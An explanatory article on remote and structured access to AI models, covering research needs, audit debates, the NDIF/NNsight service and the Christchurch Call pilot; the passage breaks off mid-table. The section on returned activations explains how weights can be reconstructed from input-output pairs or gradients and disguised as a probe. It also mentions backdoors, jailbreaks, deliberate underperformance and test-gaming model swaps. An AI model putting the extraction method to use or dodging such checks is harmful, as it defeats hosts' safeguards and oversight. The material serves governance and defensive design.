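# Remote and structured access to AI models: how outside researchers and governments study weights they do not hold

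## What outside researchers need from a model, and why developers keep the weights

A large language model is a very big file of numbers and a program that computes with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep that file for their strongest models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers send text in and get text back but never hold the model. Academic researchers, independent testing organisations and government institutes want to study the same models, often much more closely than a customer would, but they usually don't get a copy either. Structured access is the general name for arrangements that let people use or study a model through a controlled interface.

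### Weights, activations and copies

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterward unless someone changes them. To process text, a computer splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The intermediate results, called activations, are different for every input.

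The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the temperature setting $T$ controls randomness. A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When $T$ is near zero, the program almost always picks the top-scoring token; higher values make it more likely to pick low-scoring ones. An ordinary user sees only the tokens it picked.

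Researchers also care about gradients. During training, the developer measures the model's error with a formula called a loss function. The gradient lists how much a slight change to each weight would change that error, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. A researcher can compute the gradient without changing the weights, to find out what the model is sensitive to.

Anyone who has the weights can compute all of this on their own computers, and can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning is a large part of why developers worry about sharing the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of a model's safety training. The commercial risk matters at least as much, because a competitor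 with the weights would have the product without having paid to train it.

Handing over a model also makes it hard to control. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives two reasons: the developer cannot reverse the decision later, and the recipient can pass the file on to people the developer never chose. Weights can also leak before a planned release. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Holding back part of the package doesn't help much either. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot released without the last bit of code needed to produce text because its makers worried about offensive output. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model,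 while the rest could not use it at all.

Keeping the weights also has drawbacks, mostly for people other than the developers. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warned that overly restricted access could delay safety research when it may be most useful and concentrate decisions about AI in a few hands.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

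OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

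OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million weights in February 2019 to the full 1.5 billion in November. Four outside groups got early access to the larger versions. Each partner signed a non-commercial legal agreement and received the model, used what OpenAI called a "secure sampling interface", or both, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The negotiations were long. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at uses by extremists. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 during this period but decided against publishing, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it was feasible. The delay therefore gained some months and little more, roughly as OpenAI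 had said it would.

With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI switched from releasing model weights to offering access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive the reply. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, the company wrote that this felt "inherently safer" than an open release "where access cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses turned up. The first reason OpenAI listed, however, was that selling the technology helped pay for its work.

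Shevlane turned this practice into a general idea. A model is both information, stored in a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that they can use. Structured access gives users the tool without the information needed to rebuild it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building another one.

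Much of this concerns customers, but Shevlane also had researchers in mind. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's plain-language summary, proposed that outsiders submit code, have it run on the developer's copy of the model and get back only the results, as some medical researchers do with health records. One objection is that this lets the developer decide who may study its product. Shevlane answered that a neutral third party or a government could decide instead, though the technology doesn't require that.

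### What the research requires

How much access researchers need depends on the question they are studying. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted types of access into a taxonomy, checked which types 66 AI safety papers had used, and interviewed 12 researchers. The questions in the table below follow their examples. The right-hand column comes from their catalogue of what three companies' public APIs offered in August 2023.

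| What the researcher does | A question that needs it | Offered by public API, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample outputs in bulk | Can the model add three-digit numbers or solve linguistics puzzles? | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Read token probabilities | Does the model predict the next word better than people do? | OpenAI only, for the five likeliest tokens |
| Read activations | Does some part of the network track whether a statement is true? | Nobody |
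| Change activations | Which components does a given behaviour depend on? | Nobody |
| Compute gradients | How could an attacker construct an input that makes the model fail? | Nobody |
| Fine-tune | When training changes one behaviour, what else changes with it? | OpenAI only, for base GPT-3 models |
| Test without safeguards | Did safety training remove an ability or only hide it? | Not in the catalogue |
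| Compare training checkpoints | At what point in training does an ability appear? | Nobody |

Access to token probabilities mostly saves effort. If a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, a researcher who samples 100 answers will estimate that figure with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, while one who can read the probability of "yes" gets it from a single query. Changing activations is the basic experiment of interpretability, the study of how a network produces its behaviour. The researcher sets some activations to zero, or replaces them with activations from a different input, and observes how the model behaves. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy has no separate row for models without safeguards. Its nearest entry is "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such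 as size or the amount of fine-tuning.

Of the 66 papers, 25 were on interpretability and 19 on alignment, meaning methods for making a model behave as its users intend. None of these relied on an API alone. The researchers used their own employer's model, one whose weights anyone could download, or, in two cases, a mixture. Of the 15 papers that evaluated models, five relied on an API alone. Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so the sample leans towards industry and the exact shares don't mean much. In interviews, seven researchers, all at universities, said that the access they could get determined which projects they took on. One wanted to study how models keep track of variables such as x and y. The largest closed models did this easily, but the open ones did it so badly that there was little point in examining the mechanism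 in them.

Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers build a "research API" with token probabilities, fine-tuning, model families, stable versions and better information about each model. They left out reading and changing internals because they thought the methods were immature and the internals too sensitive, since anyone with comprehensive access to activations can work out the weights approximately. But they noted that a researcher may not need to see the raw numbers. For instance, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that detects some feature from a model's activations, without looking at the activations. A service could therefore run a researcher's code next to the model and send back only the result.

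### The argument over output-only testing

In early 2024, nearly all outside testing of closed models was black-box, meaning that testers could only send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little for a serious audit. They distinguished it from grey-box access, which adds some internal values, and white-box access, which lets the auditor see and change everything. They also described "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results.

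Their main complaint was that black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. Black-box methods had already proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour) and some kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get past a model's refusals). A black-box tester also can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a dangerous question gets no answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or a filter may have blocked it.

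Casper and colleagues used the example of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can try many conversations with conservative and liberal users and look for pandering. An auditor with access to activations can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model won't pander on this point, because the model doesn't seem to represent the difference. But the classifier may also fail because it is a poor one, a standing problem with this kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues conceded that interpretability methods were imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones.

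*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is not enough, since a minimum requirement need not be sufficient.

Since then the requests have become more specific. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed what access evaluators had and what they lacked in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. One of the evaluators' main requests is a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse, along with the ability to switch off the filters. They also want the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, because it can help to distinguish a real inability from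 a refusal or a deliberately poor effort. Other requests include log-probabilities, fine-tuning, activations and gradients, as well as information about what the training data covered, how the developer ran its own tests and what those tests found. Charnock and colleagues grouped these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

The meanings of "white-box" and "grey-box" have shifted slightly. Casper and colleagues counted fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues classed ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. Asking which operations an evaluator could perform is safer than relying on these labels.

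Time may be what outside researchers lack most. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had less than a week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but not to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Such short access fits poorly with official support for outside testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain, called third-party evaluators "crucial" in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

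### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, chiefly their test questions. If the questions reach the developer, they may end up in training data, deliberately or by accident, and a good score may then reflect memorization. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, gave the problem a simple formal shape. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs to get from the owner. Let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

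$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

The evaluator would like to see the model's activations, which the developer would rather not show. Their interests also conflict over the test questions. The developer doesn't strictly need to read them, but it does need some assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and isn't, for example, extracting the model. The simplest way to get that assurance is to monitor the evaluation, which exposes the questions to the developer.

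When a developer runs the API, it can see every question an outside researcher asks, because the questions pass through its machines. Some companies promise certain customers that they will keep no record, but Bucknall and colleagues doubted that an outsider could verify this. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles for testing reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one.

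There is a case for letting developers test their own models. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff said they could have helped find more if they had known the auditors' methods in advance. Bucknall and colleagues accepted that developers often know best how to test their own models, but still preferred to give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

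Secrecy about versions raises the separate problem of model identity, which is whether the model an outsider tested is the one the developer actually uses or sells. A developer has a motive to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more compliant one. Bucknall and colleagues compared this with Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and cut back the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and the model never leaves its control.

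Even an honest developer may sell a model that differs from the one evaluators tested, because a model can change a good deal in the last weeks before release. Bucknall and colleagues suggested giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would help two evaluators confirm that they had tested the same version, provided that the developer labels its models truthfully. For proof that does not depend on the developer's honesty, the researchers looked to cryptographic methods that did not yet exist in a robust form.

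### Four forms of access and five questions

In practice outsiders reach a model they don't hold in one of four ways.

The most common form of access is an ordinary API. The developer runs the model, and outsiders send it inputs and receive its outputs. The API may also offer token probabilities or fine-tuning. This kind of access is cheap and works from anywhere, but the developer can see every input and output.

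A remote service that runs the researcher's code gives deeper access. The researcher writes a program that reads or changes the model's activations, and the host runs it and returns the results but keeps the weights. Casper and colleagues called the fullest version "de facto" white-box access, since the researcher can do anything except copy the model. In one variant, the researcher develops the program on a mock model before submitting it to run on the real one. The host may insist on reading the code before running it, which is a sensible way to protect the weights but makes it harder to keep a test secret.

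An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. It can in principle protect both the developer and the researcher, because the machine's operator can't read the weights or the questions inside it.

The last option is on-site access, where an evaluator uses the developer's machines at its premises, under supervision and a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues thought this more flexible than an API and pointed to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends out more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Those inspectors work under treaties, while most AI evaluators depend on the developer's invitation.

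These forms can be combined, and two services of the same form can differ greatly in what they permit. Five questions reveal the differences.

1. Who runs the machine? The operator can usually see what happens on it, and can usually switch it off.
2. What can the outsider see and do? This covers the operations in the table above, and also time, documents and the freedom to publish.
3. What stops a leak, in either direction? The barrier may be hardware, a contract, a person who checks the results before they go out, or simply the wish to be invited back.
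4. How does the outsider know that the model is genuine? Often the answer is that the developer said so.
5. Who can end the access, and how fast? The power to withdraw a model was the original attraction of structured access for developers. For a researcher halfway through an experiment, or a government that has come to depend on the results, the same power is a risk.

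## The National Deep Inference Fabric: remote experiments on open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a public research service that runs researchers' experiments on large AI models and returns the results. A team at Northeastern University built it. All the models on it are open-weight, so NDIF has no weights to keep secret. It exists mainly because few university groups have a computer that can hold the largest open models, even though anyone may download them. A developer could use the same kind of service to let outsiders study a closed model.

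### Money, machines and users

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern, directs the project. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2 May 2024) reports a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds university research. The agency is committing the money in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, an entry in a database of government awards, lists a first commitment of $1.6 million and a later total of about $6.2 million.

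The main computers belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, not to Northeastern. NSF's announcement named NCSA's DeltaAI cluster, while NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the hardware as NCSA's Delta, with Nvidia H200 and older A40 graphics processors (GPUs).

In 2026, NDIF offered models ranging from small ones to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. The project's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF offers to load other models on demand, including training checkpoints. The page gives totals of more than 100 universities and labs and more than 1,000 research citations, but no total for individual users. The citations probably include work by people who used only the project's software, on their own machines.

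The service is free. To start, a researcher registers for a key and installs a Python package called NNsight, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. People who don't write code can use Workbench, a web application. NNsight is available worldwide, but NDIF reserves the NSF-funded computers for researchers and educators with an American affiliation or an American collaborator.

### One experiment, step by step

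Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, introduced the software with an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models. They gave the model the words "The truth is the" and forced three of its neurons (single numbers inside a layer) to a high value. The model then continued with "lie" where it would otherwise have written "truth". In NNsight the whole experiment takes about three lines:

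```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    answer = lm.output.save()
```

The first line gives the prompt and specifies that the experiment runs on NDIF. The second sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to 10 at the last token of the prompt. The third marks the model's output to be sent back to the researcher. Anyone who has used PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write neural networks, will recognise the notation.

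NNsight records the operations in these lines and waits until the end of the block to run the model, which programmers call deferred execution. The researcher's laptop holds only a "meta" version of the model, which has layer names and array shapes but no weights. That is enough to catch many mistakes, such as adding two arrays of different sizes, before the experiment leaves the laptop.

The recorded operations make up what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. A neural network is already a graph in this sense, because values feed into operations and operations produce new values. Let the model's own graph be $C = (V, A, E)$, with values $V$, operations $A$ and arrows $E$ between them, and let the researcher's additions be a second graph $C' = (V', A', E')$. Two sets of arrows join them:

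$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The arrows in $\mathcal{G}$, called getters, carry a value from the model into one of the researcher's operations. The setters in $\mathcal{S}$ carry a value from the researcher's graph back into the model, as when the example sets three neurons to 10. The combined graph cannot contain a loop, so a researcher cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 during the same pass.

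When the block ends, NNsight writes the graph out in JSON, a common text format, and sends it to NDIF. The service puts it in a queue and then passes it to the GPUs that hold the model. Llama 3.1 405B is too large for one GPU, so NDIF splits its weights into slices across many. If an experiment reads or changes a value that lies across several slices, the software collects the pieces, applies the researcher's operations and splits the result again. The software frees the memory of each intermediate value as soon as no later step uses it. The laptop then downloads only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`.

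### Sharing one copy among many users

NDIF keeps one loaded copy of each model, which all users share. This works only if one researcher's changes can't affect another's results, so NNsight applies the changes for the length of a run and then removes them. Users can't work on the shared weights directly, only on a copy of them. They send the server a graph, which is a list of operations that NNsight supports, including PyTorch's 217 basic operations on arrays, so they can't run arbitrary code there. Garçon, a system that Anthropic built for its own researchers, did run arbitrary code, which would have made sharing a model unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy.

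The permitted operations still cover most of what interpretability researchers do. Researchers can read and change activations, compute gradients, train a probe on the server, or fine-tune the model by training a small add-on.

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, the server handled one request at a time, so people sharing it had to queue. The researchers simulated between 1 and 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B at once, each requesting the output of a random layer. The median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and individual waits became less predictable. The team planned to run several people's experiments in one pass but had not yet done so.

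They also compared NDIF with running the same software on a computing cluster that the researcher has to reserve and set up. The comparison used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. For example, the two prompts might be "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". If the researcher copies a layer-5 activation from the end of "Colosseum" to the end of "Louvre", Llama 3.1 8B answers "Rome" for the Louvre. So by that layer the activation already carries enough information about the building to determine the city. The speed test used a batch of 32 examples of a different task. In the table, OPT is an older family of open models, also from Meta.

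| Model | Loading, own cluster | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own cluster | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that remote execution saves time for models with about 3 billion weights or more. All of that saving comes from not having to load the model, since patching by itself was slower on NDIF at every size they measured. A group that already has the model in memory and wants to run thousands of experiments would therefore finish sooner on its own machines. Most groups don't have the machines to do this, so the difference in speed hardly matters to them.

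The comparison with Petals is more relevant to remote access. Petals spreads a model over volunteers' computers and lets researchers change activations on their own computers, so every change requires sending activations to the researcher and back over the internet. The two systems produced ordinary output at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it made the change on the server and returned only a score.

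### Do researchers want bigger models?

The case for NDIF assumes that researchers would study large models if they could. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked for evidence in 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models, drawn from the references of a 2024 interpretability survey. For each paper they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40%. In 2019–2020 the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model under study, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

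These figures show that the gap exists, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. Researchers may pick small models because they are cheaper to run, because earlier papers used them, or because mechanisms are easier to find in them.

NDIF lists 32 papers that used the service, which is some evidence of demand. A 2026 conference poster from Northeastern, *NDIF*, highlights work on how models represent the same concept in different languages, and on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what someone else believes. Researchers may learn little about either topic from a very small model.

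### eDIF, the European version

NDIF publishes its server code, and in 2025 a group in Germany used it to build a European version. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences that ran from 12 May to 25 June on eight Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. The largest model the group used often was a version of Llama with 70.6 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further. It took up five of the eight GPUs.

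Sixteen of the 29 applicants were accepted, and they came from seven countries. Use rose from a few requests a day in May to more than 700 on the busiest day in late June. The server mostly handled the load, though models sometimes froze and runs were interrupted. The most telling complaint was that downloading saved activations could take up to 30 minutes.

Users rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. About half thought it had saved them 10–30% of their time, a further third said 30–50%, and one person said more. Heithoff and colleagues admitted that few participants gave feedback, and those shares are consistent with as few as six respondents. The usage logs are better evidence. They show that participants mostly used GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, and a model with 8 billion, although a 70-billion-weight model was available for free. Participants may have been trying out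 their methods on small models first, since they had only six weeks. Still, their choices suggest that lack of hardware only partly explains the gap in the survey.

Heithoff and colleagues also tried to move the system to a shared university supercomputer with AMD chips. The chips required only minor adjustments, but the supercomputer's rules were harder to satisfy because it gives each job a fixed time slot, and a service like NDIF has to run continuously. After the pilot, the Ansbach server remained open to selected users, and the group was negotiating for newer GPUs at Heilbronn University.

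### The five questions for NDIF

NCSA supplies the machines and the Northeastern team runs the service on them. Outsiders can do almost everything that an owner of the weights could, but their jobs have to wait in a queue. They don't need permission to publish. NDIF only asks them to cite the paper and send an email.

The National Deep Inference Fabric runs models whose weights are public, so it doesn't need to keep them secret. It also does little to hide the researcher's work. Prompts and code reach the server in a form it can execute, so its operators could read them. This is fine for a university experiment with no sensitive prompts, but not for an evaluator with confidential test questions.

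Researchers can verify which model NDIF is running more easily than with any closed model, because they can download the same weights, run the same prompt and compare the scores for the next token. A single good GPU is enough for Llama 3.1 8B, but checking the 405-billion-parameter version would require a cluster or a second host. NDIF has no obvious reason to swap models, and any error seems more likely to come from a difference in settings, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save memory.

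Several bodies could cut off access. NSF could stop paying, NCSA could reassign the GPUs, and Northeastern could withdraw a key. The company behind a model also has some control, because NNsight fetches the meta version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the company can decide who gets access. But none of them can end the research, since the weights, NNsight and the server code are public and someone else can set up another host, as the Ansbach group did.

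### How returned activations give away the weights

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues called the lack of closed models a key limitation of NDIF, but thought it was technically feasible for companies to offer the same kind of access to them. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues argued that American companies were holding back interpretability by blocking the access it requires.

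The difficulty is the one that Bucknall and Trager raised: anyone who sees enough activations can work out the weights. A linear layer, the most common building block of a language model, multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$:

$$y = Wx$$

Suppose $W$ has two columns. The input $(1, 0)$ returns the first column and the input $(0, 1)$ returns the second, so two questions reveal the whole matrix. In general, if $W$ has $n$ columns, take $n$ inputs, none of which is a combination of the others. Write them side by side as the columns of a square matrix $X$, and do the same with the outputs to get $Y$. Then

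$$Y = WX \quad \Rightarrow \quad W = YX^{-1}$$

Llama 3.1 405B has a hidden size of 16,384, meaning that 16,384 numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. A weight matrix that takes those numbers as input has 16,384 columns, so 16,384 independent pairs of input and output determine it exactly. Each token of ordinary text supplies one pair at every layer, so the thief would need about 12,000 words of English. Because computers round the numbers and the activations of real text tend to resemble one another, a careful thief would collect more pairs than this minimum and find the matrix that fits them best.

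NNsight was not designed to prevent this, so it is easy to do. Users can access the input and output of every part of the network. In the November 2026 version of nnsight, they can also apply a part of the model to a value they choose, so they could pass in $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ and the other standard basis vectors directly. Gradients also reveal the weights, because the gradient of the $i$-th output with respect to $x$ is the $i$-th row of $W$. A code sample in the NNsight paper trains a linear map on the server to predict one layer's output from the previous layer's, then returns the map's weights. If a user runs the same code on a single linear layer, the map will approach $W$. A reviewer who read the code line by line might well mistake it for an ordinary probe.

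### What a host of closed weights would have to limit

Banning suspicious operations is a weak defence against model theft, because legitimate research uses the same operations. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes limiting how much data leaves the server, in addition to contracts that forbid extraction. Stealing a very large model would then take all users' combined download allowance for "many months or years", and an attentive host would notice.

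The sizes partly support this. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 GB. The network in the Petals test carried about 60 MB per second, which is fast enough to copy out 810 GB in under four hours. So the limit has to be far below the network's capacity. It also has to allow for compression, because a copy at four bits per weight takes only about 200 GB and may work nearly as well.

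Call the size of the smallest useful copy $S$, the number of users who might work together $N$, the number of days the model stays on the service $t$, and the daily allowance per user $B$. The host needs

$$B \cdot N \cdot t \ll S$$

If $S$ = 200 GB and the host accepts that at most a tenth of the copy could get out over a year, each of 100 users may download about 550 KB a day. One activation vector of Llama 3.1 405B takes 33 KB, so the daily allowance covers 16 of them, or one layer's activations for about a sentence. But if an experiment returns a single four-byte number, such as the change in the probability of "Rome", the same allowance covers about 137,000 results.

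A limit on output has an advantage over reading the code, because it caps how much information any program can send out without the host having to work out what the program is for. The limit must count everything the user receives, including error messages. The host must also know who its users are, or one thief could get around the limit by opening many accounts.

Much research would still be possible because its results are small. Activation patching usually produces a score. A probe that detects one feature is a vector of 16,384 numbers, or 33 KB. Steering experiments, which push activations in some direction to see how the text changes, return text.

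The losses would fall mainly on exploratory work. Many researchers save a large set of activations and look through them on their own machine, often before they know what they are looking for. The layer outputs of Llama 3.1 405B for a 1,000-token document take up about 4 GB, which would take 20 years to download at 550 KB a day. Other groups could no longer reanalyse the saved activations behind a published result. Research with sparse autoencoders would also suffer. These are second networks that break activations down into many thousands of features that people can try to interpret. One with 100,000 features for this model has at least 1.6 billion weights of its own, so it and the tools for studying it would have to stay on the server. eDIF's users already noted the lack of support for training sparse autoencoders there. Researchers could study the model's weights themselves, for instance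 by comparing a matrix before and after safety training, only through summaries the host allowed.

Bau's memo describes a design for the download limit but reports no trial of it. The closest practical evidence comes from eDIF, where slow downloads interfered with people's work even though nobody was trying to hold data back. This suggests that a deliberate limit could also hinder researchers, but it doesn't show whether the limit would stop a determined thief.

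A limit on downloads also doesn't address some of a developer's concerns. The meta version of the model on the researcher's laptop reveals the number of layers and their sizes, which companies often treat as trade secrets, though researchers working with secure enclaves have treated NNsight as a way to hide such details. A researcher who can change activations may be able to switch off a model's refusals, and dangerous instructions fit easily into 550 KB. Bau suggested that neutral hosts hold the weights, starting with the NSF-funded service, so that neither side would have to trust a competitor. A developer would then have to put its most valuable file on someone else's computers. If it ran the service itself, it would keep the file but could read every experiment that outsiders sent.

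## The Christchurch Call pilot: research questions sent to private platform data

In 2023, four outside researchers studied records of what the algorithms of LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion had recommended to users. The platforms ran the researchers' code on their own computers, and the researchers did not see the records. The pilot was the first phase of the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, whose aim was to find out whether such algorithms lead people to extremist material.

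### Why the talks about access stalled

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report found that online content had helped radicalise the attacker. Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron then launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and internet companies promised, among other things, to review algorithms that might drive users towards terrorist content. The UK government's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* gives this history as told by OpenMined, the non-profit that built the pilot's software.

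The companies held the data and ran the algorithms, so outsiders could do little without their cooperation. The OECD's *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* (2025), a report that the Global Partnership on AI wrote in late 2022, describes one group's attempt to gain access. The group wanted to compare users whose feeds are arranged by a recommender with users who see posts in chronological order, and check whether the first group engages more with extremist content. Twitter had already published a study of political posts that used this design.

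Such a study needed agreement from engineers, lawyers and managers at each company. Engineers had to settle what to measure and how outsiders could check that the study ran as planned. Lawyers had to consider users' privacy, the terms of service and trade secrets, and managers had to approve the cost. In one international working group, no company engineers took part, so the researchers heard about technical obstacles second-hand. The existing forms of access were also unattractive. Researchers could travel to a secure facility, use an API built for a narrow purpose, or work in a "clean room" that deletes all data and code after a fixed period, and they often took on legal liability.

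Twitter informally offered to run the study, but wanted to combine it with a new project on privacy technology. The researchers had doubts because Twitter's earlier study had worked without any such technology, and waiting for the software would delay evidence that lawmakers needed soon. They also thought outside auditors would still need some access to the company's systems. The discussion lapsed, but a larger project soon took up the idea.

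In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced the initiative, with OpenMined as the developer. They planned about nine months of work costing roughly US$1.5 million, according to the announcement, which Hearn (2022) reposted in *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes*. New Zealand and Microsoft contributed money, and Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. The announcement describes the American contribution only as support. The most important platforms were Meta, Google and TikTok, and Rawhiti-Connell pointed out in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement* that none of them had joined.

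### How the project lost Twitter

The first test was supposed to take place at Twitter, where trusted partners would use OpenMined's software and the original data to reproduce the company's study of political posts. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* had already introduced a joint project with Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in January 2022. At the launch in September, Vijaya Gadde, who led Twitter's legal and policy work, called the software "a key building block" (RNZ, 2022).

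About five weeks later, Elon Musk bought Twitter and fired Gadde and people from the ethics team. The New Zealand government lost the entire team it had planned to work with, according to a commentary in the NZ Herald.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions a "similar" collaboration with Twitter alongside those with LinkedIn and Dailymotion, but the UK government page and OpenMined's summary of the results list deployments only at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Most likely the Twitter partnership existed but never produced a working deployment. LinkedIn, one of the two platforms that did open their data, belongs to Microsoft, which was a sponsor.

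### Structured transparency

OpenMined's software is an attempt to implement structured transparency, an idea Trask, Bluemke and colleagues described in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can learn what, when, and how they can use it. For example, a secret ballot reveals the total but hides each person's vote, and a bomb-sniffing dog shows its handler whether a bag contains explosives without showing what else is in it. Shevlane's structured access concerns the use of a model, while structured transparency covers any kind of information.

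Trask and colleagues identified three problems that make this difficult with ordinary documents and data. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can reuse it as they like. The bundling problem is that people often have to reveal more than the one fact needed. For example, a driver's licence shown to prove that its holder is old enough to enter a bar also reveals an address. The recursive oversight problem arises when a trusted third party inspects the whole bundle and reports only the one fact, because somebody then has to oversee the third party.

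They divided a solution into five components. The right-hand column applies these to the 2023 pilot.

| Component | What it should guarantee | What provided it in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
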